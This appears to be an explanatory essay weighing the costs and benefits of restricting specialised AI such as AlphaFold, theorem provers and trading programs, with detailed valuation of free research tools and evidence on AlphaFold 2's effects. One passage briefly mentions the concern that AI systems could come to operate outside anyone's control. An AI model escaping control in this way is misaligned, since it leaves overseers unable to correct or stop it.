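# Costs and benefits of restricting specialised AI systems in science and economics

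## Specialised AI systems and the ways to restrict them

A specialised AI system, which many writers call "narrow AI", is one built for a single kind of task. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that comes with a small program to check every step. Proofs in this form are called formal proofs. In finance, an execution system learns from past market data how to split a large order for shares into small ones and time them so that the price moves as little as possible before the order is complete. None of these systems can do the work of the other two.

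A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually trained on text and code, that people can use for many unrelated tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can draft a contract, fix a computer program or explain a theorem.

Governments, biosecurity researchers and campaigners have proposed restrictions on some specialised AI systems, and restrictions on AI in general that would also cover specialised systems. A restriction is any rule that limits the training, data, release, access or use of an AI system. It stops or slows some work, but it may also prevent harm. Whether a given restriction is worth having depends on how much work it holds back and how much harm it prevents.

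### Where the line runs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, uses AlphaFold 2 as the example of a narrow tool. AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, is harder to classify. The report lists it as general-purpose because users can adapt such models to other jobs in biology, but the report's glossary describes AI tools for biology and chemistry as "specialised AI models".

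According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^23. The Commission treats this test as a guide, so other facts about a model can override the result. Freshfields, a law firm, points out that a model limited to a task such as transcribing speech does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its developer used. A protein model appears not to count either, because it produces neither language nor pictures. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, calls this a dangerous gap, since some biological AI models (models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences) take as much computing power as the language models that the law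 covers.

Part of the problem is that "general-purpose" combines several properties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes six in its definition: scale, range of tasks, training on unlabelled data, use as a base for other systems, advanced performance and high impact. A large protein model can have most of these and still do nothing outside biology. The range of tasks is what matters when weighing a restriction, because it determines whose work would stop. AlphaFold 3 is specialised by that test, since it isn't used for unrelated tasks such as drafting contracts.

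### General-purpose models doing specialised work

General-purpose models have become strong at theorem proving. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 access to the proof language Lean and a set of supporting tools, with no extra training in writing proofs. The system proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard annual mathematics contest for undergraduates, two more than Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. One of the tools was another general-purpose model that first worked out the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The system proved four problems without this helper and 11 with it. It proved the last one after the team had it split off the key step and work on that separately. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), a later Claude model proved 10 of the same 12 problems in Rocq, a different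 proof language.

Specialised systems still do better on other tests. On the problems in *MathAdv* (2026), Goedel-Prover-V2 succeeded 21.88% of the time and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 only 10.62%. The two best systems in that comparison both used Lean's checker to guide their search, as did the Claude system that solved the Putnam problems. Some of the gap may therefore come from access to the checker rather than from specialised training.

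In protein folding, by contrast, general-purpose chat models perform poorly. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of proteins without any tools. The models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224 on TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match with the real structure. Chains laid out as a random walk scored 0.138 to 0.149, so the chat models were barely folding the proteins. The team then joined a small general-purpose model to a ready-made folding model, which is still a specialised system. The pair reached 0.808 on the set of proteins used during development, against 0.869 for the specialised ESMFold, but the general-purpose model's accuracy on 350 questions from a broad academic test fell from 77.4% to 70.3% in the process.

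A general-purpose model can make up for its weakness by running the specialised software. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), a language model operated Rosetta, a software suite for modelling large molecules, and matched the best specialised design models at one standard task. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) found that the best of 15 general-purpose models could choose and run specialised protein tools, while seven of the 15 refused every task.

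The effects of a restriction differ by field. If a rule shut down specialised provers, mathematicians could move much of their work to general-purpose models. Chat models could not replace structure predictors in this way, because they rely on calling those predictors as tools.

### The points at which a rule can act

A restriction on training limits who may train a model, limits the model's size or sets conditions for training it. Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The United States restricts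 access to hardware. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, especially in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) notes that a fairly light model, tuned on detailed genetic data, can design new phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary research would miss such a model.

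Restrictions can also apply to training data. Anyone can download virus genomes from public archives, and the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists such open databases among the things that could enable AI-assisted pathogen design, which it ranks as the gravest long-term threat. A restriction might, for example, allow only vetted laboratories to train models on the sequences of viruses that infect people.

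Restrictions on release apply to a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model does with an input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Hopkins observes that developers often release biological models openly, including AlphaFold and Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. From January 2025, the United States restricted release on paper through an export control on the weights of very advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed it.

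Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, that users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and that they can run the model where no one monitors it. A government can later order a company to switch off a hosted model, but once the weights are public, it can do little more than restrict later versions.

A developer that keeps a model's weights and runs the model on its own computers can restrict access by deciding who may use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users before giving them certain advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These checks are company policy, though a law could require them. An arrangement with stricter checks for riskier tools is usually called managed access.

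A restriction on use forbids particular uses of a system but leaves the system available. AI companies' terms, for instance, prohibit using their systems for terrorism. A law that barred competing landlords from setting their rents through one shared program would be another example, because the program would stay legal and a single landlord could still use it.

Some rules with the same purpose do not restrict AI systems. A person needs physical DNA to turn a virus design into a real virus. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays a report from the journal *Science* on a US policy of 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers who check their customers and screen their orders. The policy does not cover other buyers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*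 asks Congress to extend it to them. Such rules affect the case for restricting a model, because harm that DNA screening already prevents cannot be counted as a benefit of the restriction.

### Who asks for restrictions, and why

The reason for restricting AI in biology is the risk of misuse. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI, together with dozens of scientists and security experts, wrote to Congress in 2026 to ask for compulsory screening of DNA and RNA orders. This requirement would apply to the companies that sell genetic material. Hopkins wants rules on the models themselves and asks the EU to state clearly that its AI Act covers biological models. The Belfer Center proposes licensed auditors for the most advanced AI models and universal DNA screening, but warns that overreaching rules could slow biomedical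 research.

In finance, regulators worry that trading programs could deepen a crash by reacting to one another, and that pricing programs could keep prices higher than they would be under competition.

The third motive is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues describe as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This concern is mostly about very capable general-purpose AI, but a broadly drafted compute limit or treaty can also cover specialised systems.

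### What to count

Every quantity in the comparison is measured against what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). If a biologist gets a protein structure from AlphaFold in an afternoon, and another program would have produced a slightly worse one the same day, AlphaFold's contribution is the slight improvement. If no other program could have produced the structure and the laboratory work would have taken a year, AlphaFold saved most of a year.

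Harm is also measured against what people could do without the AI system. The increase in their ability to do something, here something harmful, is called uplift. To measure it, researchers set two groups the same task, giving one group the system and the other only ordinary alternatives, such as a web search. If 10 people in 100 succeed with the web alone and 14 in 100 succeed with the system as well, the uplift is four percentage points. Someone who tested only the group with the system would wrongly attribute all 14 successes to it, including the ten that would have happened anyway.

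Private value is the gain to a system's owner or user, while social value is the gain to everyone taken together. Either can be much larger than the other. Suppose a trading firm's program earns it $10 million a year by reacting faster than its rivals, and $9 million of that would otherwise have gone to those rivals. The private value is $10 million, but the social value is at most about $1 million unless the program also helps outsiders, for example by making shares cheaper to trade. A free protein predictor, by contrast, may earn its owner nothing while it saves thousands of laboratories time. Any assessment of a restriction should count the social value it destroys, and the owner's lost profit is a poor measure of that.

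### The steps of the judgement

With those terms in hand, the judgement goes in this order.

1. Estimate the social value of the system, and how much of it the restriction would block.
2. Estimate the harm that the system adds, over what people could do without it.
3. Estimate the share of that added harm which the restriction would remove.
4. Subtract from the blocked value whatever users would recover by other means. The part they recover is the substitution share.
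5. Compare the value that remains lost with the harm removed.

In symbols, let V be the social value that the restriction blocks in a year, s the substitution share, H the expected harm that the system adds in a year, and r the share of the harm that the restriction removes. Then

net benefit of the restriction = r × H − (1 − s) × V

Suppose a restriction blocks $100 million of value a year and users recover 70% of it through other tools, leaving a lasting cost of $30 million a year. Suppose also that the restricted system adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $50 million a year. If the restriction removes 40% of that harm, it saves $20 million a year, for a net loss of $10 million. If users recover 85% of the blocked value instead, the cost falls to $15 million and the restriction produces a net gain of $5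 million a year.

The values of s and r should be chosen together, because the tools that let an honest researcher get round a restriction are often open to a dishonest one too. For example, if copies of a restricted model are already on the internet, researchers will lose little, but the restriction will not prevent much harm either. Anyone who claims a high value for both must identify a safeguard that lets researchers through and stops attackers, such as an identity check, a licence or a laboratory's approval, and show that it works.

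## How to put a value on a research tool that is given away

When a laboratory buys a microscope for £50,000, the sale shows that the microscope is worth at least that much to the laboratory. If the maker charges different prices over the years, an economist can see how many laboratories buy at each price and estimate what the buyers gain beyond what they pay.

The price of a free tool doesn't show how much it is worth to each user. For example, three researchers might download a protein predictor for nothing, though it saves one of them trouble worth £5, another £500 and another £50,000.

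Economists have to estimate the value of a free research tool indirectly. Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026) tries several ways of doing so for the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), near Cambridge in England, which runs about 30 free biological databases. These include UniProt, a catalogue of proteins, and the AlphaFold Database, which holds structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. Most of what the institute offers is data rather than AI, but the problem of valuing it is the same, and the consultants published their questions and calculations in detail. EMBL-EBI, which depends largely on public funders, commissioned the report.

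### One survey, four totals

The consultants first had to estimate how many people use the databases. Computers at 41 million internet addresses visited them in 2024, but one person uses many addresses in a year. The consultants divided by 80, a ratio that Fomitchev worked out from website logs in 2010, and after some small adjustments arrived at about 520,000 direct users. Work by Mishra and colleagues (2020) suggests that the ratio could be 40, which would double the number of users and every total that depends on it.

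They then surveyed users in June and July 2025 and got 2,563 responses, though far fewer people answered the questions about money and time. They multiplied the average answers by the number of users to get the report's headline figures.

| Measure | Average answer | Calculation | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | £3,352 a year | × 520,000 users | £1.7bn |
| Time saved | 2.2 hours a day | × £46 an hour × about 220 working days × 520,000 users | £11.8bn |
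| Value of time spent | 1.1 hours a day | × £46 an hour × about 220 working days × 520,000 users | £5.8bn |
| Returns on research | (no separate question) | 40% × (£11.8bn + 67% of £5.8bn) | £6.3bn |

The inputs are rounded, so multiplying them out gives slightly different totals. Running the databases costs about £110 million a year, far less than any of the four estimates. That comparison may be enough for a funder deciding whether to keep paying, but someone weighing a restriction has to compare the lost value with a harm, and may reach opposite answers at £1.7bn and £11.8bn.

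### Replacement cost

Replacement cost is what users would have to spend to get the same thing another way. Frontier Economics asked people how long they would need to re-create the dataset or tool they used most, and 54% said they could not do it. Among those who gave a usable time, the median was 150 hours and the mean was 951. At £46 an hour, the median comes to £6,900. But those who thought they could find an equivalent elsewhere gave a median search time of only 8 hours, or £368, and a sensible user would try that first. The consultants did not turn these answers into a headline total.

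Replacement cost measures the loss only if the user would pay it. If a dataset is worth £200 to a researcher and would cost £6,900 to replace, she will do without it, and her loss is £200. Replacement cost is therefore an upper limit on the loss, which can be far lower.

With AI systems the gap can become absurd, because they produce results in bulk. Scientists had determined the structures of about 180,000 proteins by experiment before AlphaFold 2, which then supplied predictions for more than 200 million. Suppose that one experimental structure costs $100,000. The replacement cost of the predictions is then

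200 million × $100,000 = $20 trillion

At $100,000 each, though, the 180,000 structures that scientists chose to determine would have cost $18 billion. Almost none of the 200 million would have sold at that price. Many belong to proteins that no one has a reason to study yet.

A more careful calculation separates the structures that someone would have paid for from the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 predictions replaced experiments that laboratories would otherwise have funded, and that researchers look up another 5 million predictions, which are worth an average of $100 each to them. At $100,000 each, the replaced experiments come to $2 billion, and the other look-ups come to $500 million. The remaining 195 million predictions have no value so far. The total is $2.5 billion, one eight-thousandth of the $20 trillion.

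### Stated willingness to pay

The consultants also asked users for the most they would pay each year to keep their access. In principle this is the right question, because the answer can reflect everything users get from the databases, including saved time and better results.

The mean answer was £3,352 and the median £89. Frontier Economics multiplied the mean by the number of users, which is the usual way to get a total from a sample, but a mean this far above the median depends on a small number of very large answers. If every user had given the median answer, the total would be £46 million, less than half the cost of running the databases. The consultants had already removed the most extreme answers and the zeros from people who objected on principle to paying for scientific data.

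Of the respondents who explained their figure, 35% based it on what they or their institution could afford, 21% on the price of other services, such as Netflix or ChatGPT, and only 9% on the benefit to their work. This probably lowers the figure, which also leaves out the value to patients and others who gain from the research without using a database themselves. On the other hand, respondents didn't actually have to pay, which makes it easy to name a generous sum.

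Such answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the consultants asked instead how much users would have to receive to give up access for a year, the median was £436 and the mean was £1 million. Multiplied by 520,000 users, that mean would put the value of the databases at £520bn a year. This question fits a restriction better, because a restriction takes away something researchers already have. But 3% of respondents named more than £10 million, and the consultants sensibly left the result out of their totals.

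### Time saved

Users reported that the databases save them 2.2 hours a day on average, or 11 hours a week. The median was 2 hours a day, so a few extreme answers did not inflate the average.

The reported time saving is still hard to reconcile with what people said they would pay. The median user reported saving two hours on a single day, worth £92 at £46 an hour, but would pay only £89 for a whole year. This may be partly because the employer benefits from the saved hours while the user imagines paying the bill, and partly because the estimates of hours saved are too high. Users had to compare their working day with a hypothetical one, and of those who explained their answer, 27% could not or would not make an estimate and another 11% had guessed. Excluding both groups lowers the mean only to 2.1 hours, so their answers were not unusually high, but the remaining answers could still be inaccurate.

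A deeper problem with the method is that it assumes researchers would do all the same work the slow way without the tool. Suppose a task worth £200 takes one hour with the tool and ten without it. The method values the nine hours saved at £414. But no one would spend ten hours, worth £460, on a task worth £200. Without the tool, the researcher would drop the task and lose £154, which is its £200 value minus £46 for the hour she now spends on it. Time saved therefore overstates the loss for every task that people would abandon, and 27% of respondents said that they could not carry on their work at all without the databases.

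The wording of the question also matters greatly. Charles Beagrie's *New report*, which announced the first study of the institute in 2016, put the efficiency gain at £1bn a year or more. Frontier Economics now gives about £4.1bn for the same study. The newer figure is in 2025 prices and is the middle of a range. The study produced a range because the original question asked people what percentage of their time they saved without making clear what period the percentage applied to.

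### Value of time spent

A researcher who spends an hour with a database must expect it to be worth at least an hour of her time, or she would do something else. On this reasoning, the value of the time people spend on a free tool is a minimum estimate of the tool's value. Survey respondents did research for 6.2 hours a day and spent 17.5% of that time, or about 1.1 hours, on EMBL-EBI's data and tools.

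Scientific Computing World, reporting on the 2021 study of the same databases, called time spent the "most direct measure" of their value. Frontier Economics more accurately calls it an imperfect proxy. Between the two studies, average time spent fell from 7.1 hours a week to 5.4 and the estimated value fell from £6.7bn to £5.8bn, although the number of users grew. If the databases had simply become quicker to use, the measure would count that improvement as a loss. It would also greatly undervalue an AI system that cut an afternoon's work to a minute.

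Time spent has another weakness as a measure of the harm a restriction would do. A researcher gives up hours to use the tool, and she gets them back if a government takes it away. Her loss is the value of the results minus the value of those hours, and time spent does not measure that difference.

The estimate also depends on which hours are counted. A narrower version in the same report counts only the time people take to find and obtain data, at a median of 5 minutes for each of 199 visits a year. That gives about £400 million instead of £5.8 billion.

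### Returns on the research enabled

Willingness to pay and hours both measure value to users. Much of the value of research goes to others, such as patients who take a new drug or a rival firm that learns from a published result. To include that value, the consultants treated research time as an investment and applied a yearly return to it.

They started with the £11.8bn of time saved, which researchers can put into other research. They added 67% of the £5.8bn of time spent, the share they treated as research that could not otherwise have happened, for a total of about £15.7bn. They then took 40% of that total, an average return from earlier studies that covers both the investor's profit and the gains to everyone else, and got £6.3bn a year.

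The 40% is an average of findings that vary widely, and an hour freed from searching for data need not be as productive as the typical hour of research. The 67% looks too high because it includes people who said they could find or rebuild what they needed, but only with significant extra time and effort. Only 29% said they could not get an equivalent from another source at all. Using 29% instead lowers the result to about £5.4bn. The change is modest because most of the £6.3bn comes from time saved, which depends on the estimate of 2.2 hours a day.

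Some well-known figures that look like returns on research measure economic activity rather than social value. Earlham Institute's *Unlocking the value of biodiversity in the UK and Ireland* credits the Human Genome Project with more than $750 billion in economic activity from an investment of $4 billion. That activity includes wages and purchases, and many of the people and machines involved would have been working elsewhere without the project.

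### Why the totals must not be added

The four headline figures overlap, so their sum, £25.6bn, is meaningless. The research returns are calculated from time saved and time spent, so adding them to those figures counts the same hours twice. Willingness to pay also overlaps with time saved, because a user who saves 11 hours a week will consider that when deciding what access is worth.

The four figures are not independent checks on one another, because all of them use the same 520,000 users and the same volunteers, and three use the same £46 an hour. Every figure is too high if keen users were more likely to fill in the survey, as seems plausible, and too low if the web logs miss half of the users. None of the figures includes people who get the data second-hand through other databases.

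*Economic impact report examines the value of open biodata infrastructure*, the announcement by the institute's parent organisation, EMBL, calls the study independent and leads with £11.8bn, the largest of the four figures. The commission is a reason to be wary of that headline figure but not to dismiss the study, whose authors published enough for readers to redo the calculations and openly discussed several of its weaknesses.

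Such a figure needs further adjustment before it can be used to judge a restriction, because the survey covered the loss of all of EMBL-EBI's resources at once, whereas a restriction might block one tool and leave the others to fill part of the gap. Users who say what they would pay for a tool, or how much time it saves them, are already comparing it with the alternatives they know. If their answers are used as V, subtracting a substitution share for those same alternatives would count them twice. Estimates based on time spent do need the subtraction, because they take no account of alternatives.

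### Delay and permanent loss

These are all yearly figures, and the cost of a restriction also depends on how many years it lasts. A ban may destroy a tool's value permanently, while a licensing process may only delay it. To compare the two, economists discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. Frontier Economics uses a discount rate of 3.5% a year, from the UK Treasury's guidance, so a £100 benefit one year from now counts as £96.62 today.

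Suppose a tool would produce £100 million of value at the end of each year for 20 years, after which something better would replace it.

- A permanent ban loses all 20 years. Discounted at 3.5%, they are worth £1,421 million today.
- A two-year delay loses the first two years, which are worth £96.6 million + £93.4 million = £190 million.

The delay costs about 13% of what the ban costs. If the replacement also arrived two years later, the tool would still have its full 20 years of use, and the delay would cost only £94 million. In this example, an assessment that counts the tool's entire value as the cost of a two-year licensing process overstates that cost at least sevenfold.

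Some delays cause permanent losses. A protein structure that would have helped during an outbreak may be of little use once the outbreak is over, and a patient who dies during a drug's two-year delay never benefits from it. In such cases, the calculation should include the full value of the missed results, even if the restriction is temporary.

### Natural experiments, and a paper that MIT disowned

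Ideally, a valuation would not depend on users imagining life without the tool. In a natural experiment, an outside event gives the tool to some researchers and not others, for reasons unrelated to how good they are. Suppose that laboratories that gain access go from 10 papers a year to 13, while similar laboratories without it go from 10 to 11. The tool's effect is then about two papers a year, because one of the three extra papers would have come anyway.

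This method measures what people did, but only in outcomes that can be counted, such as papers and patents, so it can miss benefits such as a better choice of drug target. The comparison also goes wrong if the two groups affect each other. The estimate is too low if the laboratories without the tool learn from the others' results, and too high if they lose grants and staff to the others. The groups must also have been alike to begin with. For this reason, Frontier Economics declined to say that the AlphaFold Database had caused the differences it found between papers that mention the database and papers that do not.

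The surest way to make the groups alike is to decide at random who gets the tool, and one paper seemed to have done this on a large scale. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) described how a big American company had introduced an AI system for discovering materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Supposedly, scientists with the system discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The author was a doctoral student at MIT, and two of the university's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it.

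In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper, and they took the matter to MIT. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT asked the site hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn, and the administrators did so within days.

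Dugan and Lahart write in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Wall Street Journal*, November 2025) that the student appears to have invented the whole study. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M, the two American materials companies that Elkan thought large enough to fit the description, both said they had not run the experiment or given him data.

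Someone who knew the field could have spotted the warning signs. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer trained in materials science, points out that very few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and that a company which had run such a trial was unlikely to give the results to a first-year student. Every outcome in the paper was clean and statistically significant, which is rare in real trials of this size. The paper also scored the novelty of every material on the same scale, whether it was an alloy or a polymer, without explaining how they could be compared.

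This removes one piece of evidence that AI speeds up the discovery of materials, but it does not show that AI has no such effect. An estimate of V that relied on the 44% figure now has no support. The precaution is to look for a second estimate that uses different data, and to calculate how much the answer would change if the most striking number in it were false.

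## What protein structure prediction has been worth

AlphaFold 2 comes closer than most research tools to giving economists a natural experiment. Google DeepMind released its predictions to everyone at once in July 2021, few biologists had expected them to be so good, and they added far more to what was known about some proteins than about others. Economists have since found effects on the experiments that determine structures and on basic research. They have also looked for effects on the search for drugs, but have found no clear sign yet of new treatments.

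### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up. Its folded shape affects which molecules it binds, what a mutation does to it and where a drug might fit. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to determine. According to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), determining one structure by experiment costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Experiments have determined the structures of fewer than one in a thousand known proteins.

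A computer can't simply try every fold. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, and testing 10^13 of them a second would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold 2 narrows the search with evidence from evolution:

1. The program takes the protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences in other organisms.
2. It lines them up and picks out positions that tend to change together. If position 20 has a larger amino acid in just those species where position 95 has a smaller one, the two probably touch in the folded protein, and one has shrunk to make room for the other.
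3. A neural network trained on structures known from experiments combines these clues and produces three-dimensional coordinates.
4. The program gives each amino acid a confidence score, up to 100, for its predicted position.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy became clear at CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The main score has a maximum of 100, and the assessors treated 90 as equal to an experiment in accuracy. Until 2016 the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached almost 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2 is nearly as accurate without a similar experimental structure to copy from as with one, which makes it useful for unfamiliar proteins.

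The predictions still contain errors. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), whose work Hill and Stein summarise, compared about 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that roughly 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need the shape the protein takes when a drug or another protein is attached.

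DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, along with 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. By July 2022 it had published more than 200 million structures. It has left viral proteins out of the public database from the start for safety reasons, which is a small voluntary restriction.

### Experimenters kept working

If AlphaFold 2's predictions could replace experiments, each cancelled experiment would save $100,000. Hill and Stein looked for such savings in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. They removed duplicates, structures from the Covid-19 virus and molecules other than proteins, which left 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024.

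The number of experimental structures deposited did not fall after July 2021, and may have risen slightly. By the end of the period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold 2 came out, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing papers about experimental structures at about the same rate.

Experimenters as a group did not turn to the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts poorly, either. The average confidence score for the proteins they chose fell by one point, which is small when scores typically vary by more than ten. However, Hill and Stein cite a narrower study, by Qian (2026), which found that structural biologists moved away from very well-predicted proteins within particular classes.

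Researchers have good reasons to keep doing experiments, such as the errors and missing shapes described above. A less defensible reason is that people with tenure and a rare skill may prefer to keep using that skill. Hill and Stein take this possibility seriously, but think it fits poorly with the fact that good journals still accept the work.

Every structural biologist got AlphaFold 2 at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how many structures would have been deposited without it. Deposits might have grown faster, so the steady total does not rule out that AlphaFold 2 replaced some experiments. But the archive so far provides no evidence that it did, and anyone who values AlphaFold 2 by the experiments it has made unnecessary needs such evidence.

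### Predictions as a starting point for experiments

The archive does contain good evidence that experimenters use the predictions. About three-quarters of the structures in the sample came from X-ray crystallography, in which a laboratory grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays through it and records a pattern of spots. Researchers then have to work out which structure would have produced that pattern.

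The easiest way to work out a protein's structure from X-ray data is molecular replacement, in which the researcher starts from the known structure of a similar protein and adjusts it until it fits the data. The usual rule is that the two proteins should share at least 30% of their sequence. Before 2021, a researcher studying a protein unlike any with a known structure often had no starting structure and had to use slower methods. A prediction from AlphaFold 2 can now serve as the starting structure.

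Hill and Stein grouped proteins by how closely they resembled proteins whose structures were already solved. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers had used molecular replacement to solve just under half of the structures of proteins with no detectable relative in the archive. That share then rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 12 points for proteins with a distant relative and five to seven points for those with close relatives, where almost everyone already used the method.

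The timing and the researchers' own records both suggest that AlphaFold 2 narrowed the gap between proteins with and without a usable relative, though other things changed in these years too. The gap had been about 40 points, started to close only after AlphaFold 2's release, and was below ten by early 2024. By then, among structures with a recorded starting model, more than half of those without a usable relative had begun from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with a usable relative.

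The saving is real but modest. Hill and Stein's figures imply that laboratories used an AlphaFold prediction as the starting point for roughly 400 structures a year. At $100,000 each, those projects cost about $40 million a year, and the prediction makes only the last step cheaper. If it saved a tenth of the cost, the gain would be $4 million a year. A prediction would be worth more where it let a laboratory solve a structure it would otherwise have given up on.

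### More research on neglected proteins

Most people who use a protein structure did not determine it themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish, had found that fertilisation requires a protein on the egg called Bouncer, but did not know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose structure nobody had solved and which nobody had linked to reproduction. The prediction suggested to the team that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that attaches to Bouncer, and further experiments supported this.

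Hill and Stein tested whether such cases add up to a broader effect on research by comparing two groups of proteins. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold 2 came out, so biologists learned little from a prediction. The other 92% had none. If AlphaFold 2 helps research, papers about the unsolved proteins should have increased relative to papers about the solved ones.

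Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The solved proteins had far more papers to begin with, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers:

relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

Hill and Stein took the papers from lists that expert curators keep for each protein, and left out papers that report structures. Research on unsolved proteins rose relative to the rest by 16% when they counted a paper once for every protein it covers, by 22% when they split each paper among its proteins, and by 25% when they kept only papers about a single protein. The effect grew to 35% to 40% by 2024. The increase appeared first in papers on what proteins do, and around 2023 in papers on disease, on how proteins interact and on how cells produce them.

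The comparison is fair only if research on the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold 2. But in Hill and Stein's March 2026 draft, research on unsolved proteins had been catching up with research on solved ones since 2017, long before anyone could use the predictions. When they extended the pre-release trend forward and subtracted it, research on unsolved proteins still showed an increase. However, the 23% increase in the draft's main table does not appear to include this correction, so part of it may be a continuation of the earlier trend.

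The April version deals with this better. Hill and Stein dropped proteins for which AlphaFold 2 offers no prediction, and sorted the rest by whether they had a structure in July 2021 instead of 2017. They also counted an unsolved protein as solved if a near-identical one had a structure. With these changes, the two groups moved almost in parallel before the release. The range of 16% to 25% is therefore the one to use, though it falls to between 7% and 17% if a protein counts as solved when it shares only 30% of its sequence with one that has a structure.

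All these figures are relative, and this matters for social value. In the version that splits papers among proteins, the number of papers per year fell after 2021 by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones:

0.744 ÷ 0.608 = 1.22, a relative rise of 22%

The fall probably means the curators have a backlog. But the figures do not show how much of the 22% is extra research rather than research that moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. They would also exaggerate the effect if curators process papers on little-known proteins sooner than other papers.

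Hill and Stein also use citations to check whether AlphaFold 2 caused the increase. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved ones did. This difference is consistent with AlphaFold 2 being the cause, but only about 2% of all the papers cited AlphaFold. If AlphaFold 2 raised research on unsolved proteins by 35%, about a quarter of the papers on those proteins would not exist without it, yet most of these extra papers do not cite it. Biologists often fail to cite their tools, and some may have built on a colleague's use of a prediction. Even so, the evidence linking AlphaFold 2 to the extra papers is less direct than the evidence for molecular replacement, where researchers name the model they started from.

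### What happened to the scientists who adopted it

Another way to measure the benefit is to follow the people who use the tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) did this in *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the group kept control of the methods and conclusions. *AI in Science* treats papers that cite AlphaFold 2, directly or through other papers, as building on it, and compares those papers and their authors with ordinary work in structural biology.

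| Outcome | Difference for those building on AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45% to 49% more |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Papers per laboratory | 5.1% more (weak evidence) |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more |
| Chance of being cited in a patent | 22.6% to 34.2% higher |
| Chance of being cited in a clinical article | About double for papers; no clear difference for researchers or laboratories |

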